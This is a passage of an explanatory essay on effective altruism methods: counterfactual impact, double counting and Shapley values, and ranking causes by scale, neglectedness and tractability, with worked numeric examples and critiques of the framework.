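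Todd also apologised to anyone whom the argument had discouraged from working at a high-impact organisation. He still used the argument to support earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, because the next person in the job would be unlikely to give away 30% or more of their income. Guzey's *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments* quotes the first edition of the book as saying that Lewis, its example, could save "dozens of lives a year" through his donations as a cancer specialist. MacAskill now puts the figure at about fourteen lives a year, from annual donations of $70,000, which is still more than three times what an extra doctor achieves in a career. Todd nevertheless calls replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give, and thinks it matters more that donors can move their money to whichever cause needs it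 most.

### When everyone claims the same lives

When several people are each necessary for a result, their counterfactual effects add up to more than the result itself. Suppose a project needs $10,000 to save two lives and achieves nothing with less. Two donors give $5,000 each. If either had not given, the project would have failed, so each can correctly claim a counterfactual effect of two lives. Their effects add up to four lives, although the project saved only two.

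The same thing happens between organisations. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* estimates that the average new member of Giving What We Can will give about $100,000 over a lifetime. After adjustments, the organisation takes credit for $15,000 of that. The member could fairly claim credit for the whole sum, and the charities that spend it could claim credit for the results.

Double counting can lead to bad decisions as well as inflated claims. Suppose each donor could instead save 1.2 lives alone with the same $5,000. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each compares two lives with 1.2 and joins in. Together they save two lives, but they would have saved 2.4 by giving separately.

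Some effective altruists have therefore proposed dividing credit by Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Here there are two orders, and a donor adds nothing by joining first and two lives by joining second, so each donor's share is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. The shares add up to the two lives saved, and because 1 is less than the 1.2 from giving separately, each donor would correctly choose to give separately.

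But Shapley values give the wrong answer once the other donor has paid and cannot get the money back. Your $5,000 will now save two lives in the joint project or 1.2 elsewhere, so joining does more good, even though your share of the credit is still only one life. The counterfactual effect is the right measure for an individual decision when other people's choices are settled or predictable. Shapley values are better for dividing credit afterwards, or for a group of funders deciding how much of the impact each should claim. If the two donors can talk before either pays, they need neither measure, because they can compare the 2 lives they would save together with the 2.4 they would save by both giving elsewhere.

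## Ranking causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability

A donor can ask the five questions about a charity because it has a programme with costs and results. A cause such as factory farming or climate change contains hundreds of possible programmes, many of which nobody has tried. In the last chapter of the book, MacAskill instead compares causes by three criteria. Scale is how many people the problem affects, and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and work other people already put into it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much progress extra resources would bring.

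MacAskill said in 2018 that scale, neglectedness and tractability are useful criteria because they let people at least begin to compare causes for which nobody has estimated cost-effectiveness. He called them "simply a heuristic" and added that a low-ranked cause may still contain outstanding opportunities. *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?* (Plant, 2019), a chapter of Michael Plant's Oxford doctoral thesis, quotes the passage.

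The three criteria match the five questions only roughly, and the matching here is an interpretation. Scale is question one applied to a whole problem: how many people would benefit, and by how much, if someone solved it completely? Neglectedness is question three. Tractability covers the part of question five about the chances of success. Question two has no matching criterion because comparing causes is the purpose of all three.

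Question four fits this framework worst because it is about what other people would do without you, while neglectedness depends on what they spend now. A disease that gets $10 million a year looks neglected even if a government is about to commit $1 billion to it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests asking how likely it is that someone else will step in, but only as a check on the neglectedness score, and says it has no general way to allow for future spending.

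### The book's ratings

Holden Karnofsky developed the criteria around 2013 for a branch of GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned them into a formula, which 80,000 Hours later published with a scoring system. The book uses the older version. A cause ranks higher if it is bigger, more neglected and more tractable, but no rule sets how much strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another.

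MacAskill applies the criteria to extreme poverty, American criminal justice reform, international labour mobility, factory farming, climate change and global catastrophic risks. He gives his ratings in words, calling labour mobility, for example, "not very tractable", because most people in countries such as Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom want less immigration. He considers its scale enormous, since about 900 million people would migrate if they could.

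A commenter on *Rich-country policy changes that could greatly benefit poor countries* was surprised by such a broad verdict on labour mobility, which includes both opening borders to everyone and changing a single law so that more foreign engineers can get visas. Voters who would never accept open borders might hardly notice the visa change, so the rating depends on which reform the rater has in mind.

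The figures for the other causes need similar care. In the references for the anniversary edition, MacAskill compares $4 trillion of American welfare spending with the $54 billion of aid that low-income countries receive. That is about $54,000 for each of the 74 million Americans in relative poverty and $78 for each of the 692 million people in extreme poverty worldwide. But the $4 trillion includes Social Security, Medicare and education, much of which goes to people who aren't poor. Even if only a tenth of it reached poor Americans, they would still get about seventy times as much each as people in extreme poverty.

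MacAskill puts nonprofit spending on factory farming at $205.7 million a year and the number of animals at 85 billion, which works out to about a quarter of a cent per animal. The 85 billion includes all land animals slaughtered for food, even those not raised on factory farms. Comparing that spending with spending on poor people requires a judgement about how much an animal's suffering matters, and none of the criteria provides one.

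The most direct criticism of how the book judges scale concerns climate change. According to *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, MacAskill mostly equated the cost of climate change with a year of lost economic growth, though he acknowledged a small but significant risk of more than 4°C of warming. The essay argues that climate change should rank higher because it could make other catastrophes more likely and may be easier to limit than effective altruists had assumed.

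### The formula and a worked example

In Cotton-Barratt's version each criterion is a ratio:

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When you multiply scale, neglectedness and tractability, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal effect a donor wants to know.

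Scale is in the formula because solving the same percentage of a bigger problem does more good. 80,000 Hours borrows an example from the physicist David MacKay, who calculated that if British people stopped leaving phone chargers plugged in, they would cut their energy use by at most 0.01%. Home insulation could save about a thousand times as much. A campaign that persuades a tenth of the country to insulate their homes therefore saves far more energy than one that persuades a tenth to unplug their chargers.

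Neglectedness is measured by dividing the extra money by the resources a field already has. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $100 million field by 1%, and those of a $10 billion field by 0.01%.

Because causes differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each criterion on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. Adding the points is then the same as multiplying the ratios. Take two invented health problems:

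| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from solving it | 10 million QALYs a year (10 points) | 100 million QALYs a year (12 points) |
| Current spending | $100 million a year (6 points) | $10 billion a year (2 points) |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 1% (4 points) | 10% (6 points) |
| Total | 20 points | 20 points |

The totals agree with a direct calculation. Doubling the spending on A costs $100 million and gains 1% of 10 million QALYs, or 100,000 QALYs. Doubling the spending on B costs $10 billion and gains 10% of 100 million QALYs, or 10 million QALYs. Both come to one QALY per $1,000.

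That is the average over the doubling, and the next dollar should do more good than that. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that every doubling solves the same share of the problem. If so, the next dollar does 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as much good as the average dollar, and the next QALY costs about $690. The correction is the same for both problems, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

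The scores are much too coarse for choosing between charities. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference of four points or more, but treats three points (a factor of about 32) or less as a close call. Bed nets, at the book's $100 per QALY, are ten times as good as spending on A or B, and that would count as a close call. The caution is justified because overestimating by a factor of about three on each of the three scores makes each one point too high and the total three points too high.

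Even a large funding gap may not settle which cause ranks higher. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* points out that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research funding. On the 80,000 Hours scale, cancer therefore scores 1.8 points higher than tuberculosis for scale and 4 points lower for neglectedness. This puts tuberculosis 2.2 points ahead, a lead that a modest difference in tractability could reverse.

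80,000 Hours doesn't believe that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, even though the scores suggest it. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on problems that look unimportant sometimes turns out to be useful.

### Where the scores go wrong

How a problem is defined can change its score. The first edition of the book put American government spending on climate change at about $8 billion a year, and spending on research into geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) at about $11 million. Geoengineering research therefore scores almost six points more for neglectedness than climate change as a whole. Someone who then gave it the full scale of climate change would count all the benefits of solving the problem but only about 1/700 of the money.

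Defining a problem more narrowly doesn't change its total score if its scale shrinks in proportion to its spending. If problem B is split into ten equal parts, each part has 10 million QALYs to gain and $1 billion of spending. Each scores two points lower than B on scale and two points higher on neglectedness, so its total is still 20. A part can score higher than the whole only if it really is a better place to spend money, as malaria is within global health. It would be misleading to conclude from malaria's high score that health is a better cause than, say, education, unless somebody had also looked for the best part of education.

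Double counting is easier to miss. Suppose someone judges tractability by what an extra $100 million would achieve, instead of what doubling the spending would achieve. For A nothing changes, because $100 million is a doubling. For B it is an increase of only 1%, which solves about 0.14% of the problem. That figure is low partly because B already has $10 billion, which also lowers B's score for neglectedness. B therefore looks about seventy times worse than A, although the two are equal. The book's verbal ratings don't prevent this mistake, because "tractable" can easily mean "easy to make progress on with the money I have".

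A problem may also be neglected for good reasons. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which plays a part in almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think it would be extremely hard. Neglect is a better sign of a good opportunity when it happens because other people don't care about those who would benefit. 80,000 Hours argues that if you care about a group ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect to find opportunities there that are about ten times as good by your own standards.

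It can also be wrong to infer that a cause is unpromising because it is crowded. 80,000 Hours reasons that mass immunisation already receives a lot of money, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for new donors. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* points out that more money means a lower marginal effect only if other things are equal. A crowded cause can therefore still be a better opportunity than a neglected one if it was extraordinarily good to begin with and the neglected one was never very good.

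*Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. One reason is that some causes are "clustered value problems", where partial progress is worth comparatively little. Eradicating a disease is partly like this. Countries had to keep vaccinating against smallpox until no cases remained. Near the end of such a campaign, the money other people have already spent makes the next dollar more valuable.

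In 2022 MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed a revision that deals with this by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how the work already done on a problem affects the value of further work. Existing work lowers that value when returns diminish, raises it when they increase, and makes no difference when they are constant. Leverage is more accurate than neglectedness, but using it requires working out which case applies, and spending figures alone won't show that. For most broad causes diminishing returns are the safer assumption, and the original criterion is easier to use.

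### Ranking problems by their best solutions

Plant's more basic objection is that you can fill in the tractability ratio only by considering specific things extra money could fund and how much of the problem they would solve. Since the aim is to do the most good, these should be the best options available rather than typical ones. So "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known solutions to poverty are more cost-effective than the best known solutions to climate change. Anyone who can estimate all three ratios already has an estimate of cost-effectiveness.

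John Halstead makes a similar objection, and treats neglectedness as just one of the things that determine tractability. Plant thinks all three factors are needed when returns diminish, but agrees that they are no shortcut. He does accept that one criterion alone can sometimes eliminate a cause:

- No solution would work. Plant's example is American gun control, where he thinks political opposition is too strong.
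- Other people will solve the problem anyway, as when a child is drowning in a pond and someone is already pulling them out.
- The problem is too small, as saving a rare species of beetle might be.

After that, Plant recommends roughly estimating the cost-effectiveness of the best solutions to each remaining problem, and then calculating it properly. He compares this to planning a holiday. You can rule out a whole country because it is too expensive, but to choose between the others you have to look at places you might stay. The danger is that people will rule out a cause before anyone has found its best solution, and then nobody will go back to look. Plant suspects that this helps to explain why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

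People who use the criteria mostly accept the point about what they measure. *Philanthropic cause prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes them as proxies for cost-effectiveness where estimating it directly is "too difficult or error-prone". 80,000 Hours recommends direct estimates when the data exist, as they often do in health, but thinks such estimates are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody has tested any solutions.

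This is a good defence of splitting the estimate into parts. Two of the parts are often fairly easy to find: health statistics give the scale of a disease, and budgets show what people spend on it. But tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls the hardest of the three to score, runs from 0 to 8 points, a 10,000-fold range. If the main uncertainty about a cause is whether anything can be done, knowing its scale and current spending hardly reduces it. The criteria are best for choosing what to investigate, as Plant suggests.

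Coefficient Giving works in much this way. It has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, starting with brief studies and going deeper only if a cause looks promising. Lead poisoning looked promising because it kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, about a hundredth of what malaria or tuberculosis attracted. There was also a specific solution to examine. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the authorities acted, and blood lead levels later fell by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving launched a lead fund in 2024 that spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling philanthropic spending on the problem. On the 80,000 Hours scale, tripling the spending on a problem lowers its neglectedness score by about one point.

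### How the rankings have moved

Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on scale than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because it has found tractability hard to predict. For example, it supported campaigns for more housing in American cities when they looked hopeless, and those campaigns have since won major reforms in New York and California. Giving tractability less weight makes sense if estimates of it are unreliable, even though the formula counts a factor of ten the same whichever criterion it comes from. A cause that seems ten times more tractable than another may on average be only three times more tractable, in which case it should gain one point instead of two.

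Progress against factory farming is a similar reason to doubt early pessimism. About 10% of American hens were cage-free in 2012, and 46% were by 2025. MacAskill attributes this increase in significant part to campaigns that effective altruists championed and funded.

According to the abstract of Plant's thesis (2019), effective altruists had three top priorities: helping the world's poorest people, ending factory farming, and preventing global catastrophes, such as nuclear war or one caused by AI. 80,000 Hours has since moved further towards preventing catastrophes, and now thinks the most pressing problems are mainly ones that could arise from AI.

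Much of that ranking depends on how 80,000 Hours defines scale. In its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), a problem's scale depends on how many lives solving it would improve, and by how much, "over the long run", which includes the lives of people not yet born. The scoring system gives 12 points both to saving 100 million QALYs a year and to reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.1%. 80,000 Hours calls such conversions extremely uncertain and says its yardsticks are not fully up to date. Someone who thinks reducing extinction risk is worth a thousand times more than this, because of everyone who might live in the future, should add six points to every problem that threatens extinction, while someone who thinks it is worth a thousand times less should subtract six. Either change is larger than the four-point difference 80,000 Hours wants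 before it is confident in a ranking.

MacAskill recalled in 2026 that when the book came out, people saw pandemics and AI as fringe concerns, "extremely speculative, or even paranoid". Since then, he says, human-level machine intelligence has gone from a distant possibility to a near-term prospect, and both causes have thriving fields of research. That growth should lower their neglectedness scores by two points for every tenfold increase in resources. If a field has grown tenfold and still deserves the same total score, its scale or tractability must be about ten times greater than people thought when it was small.
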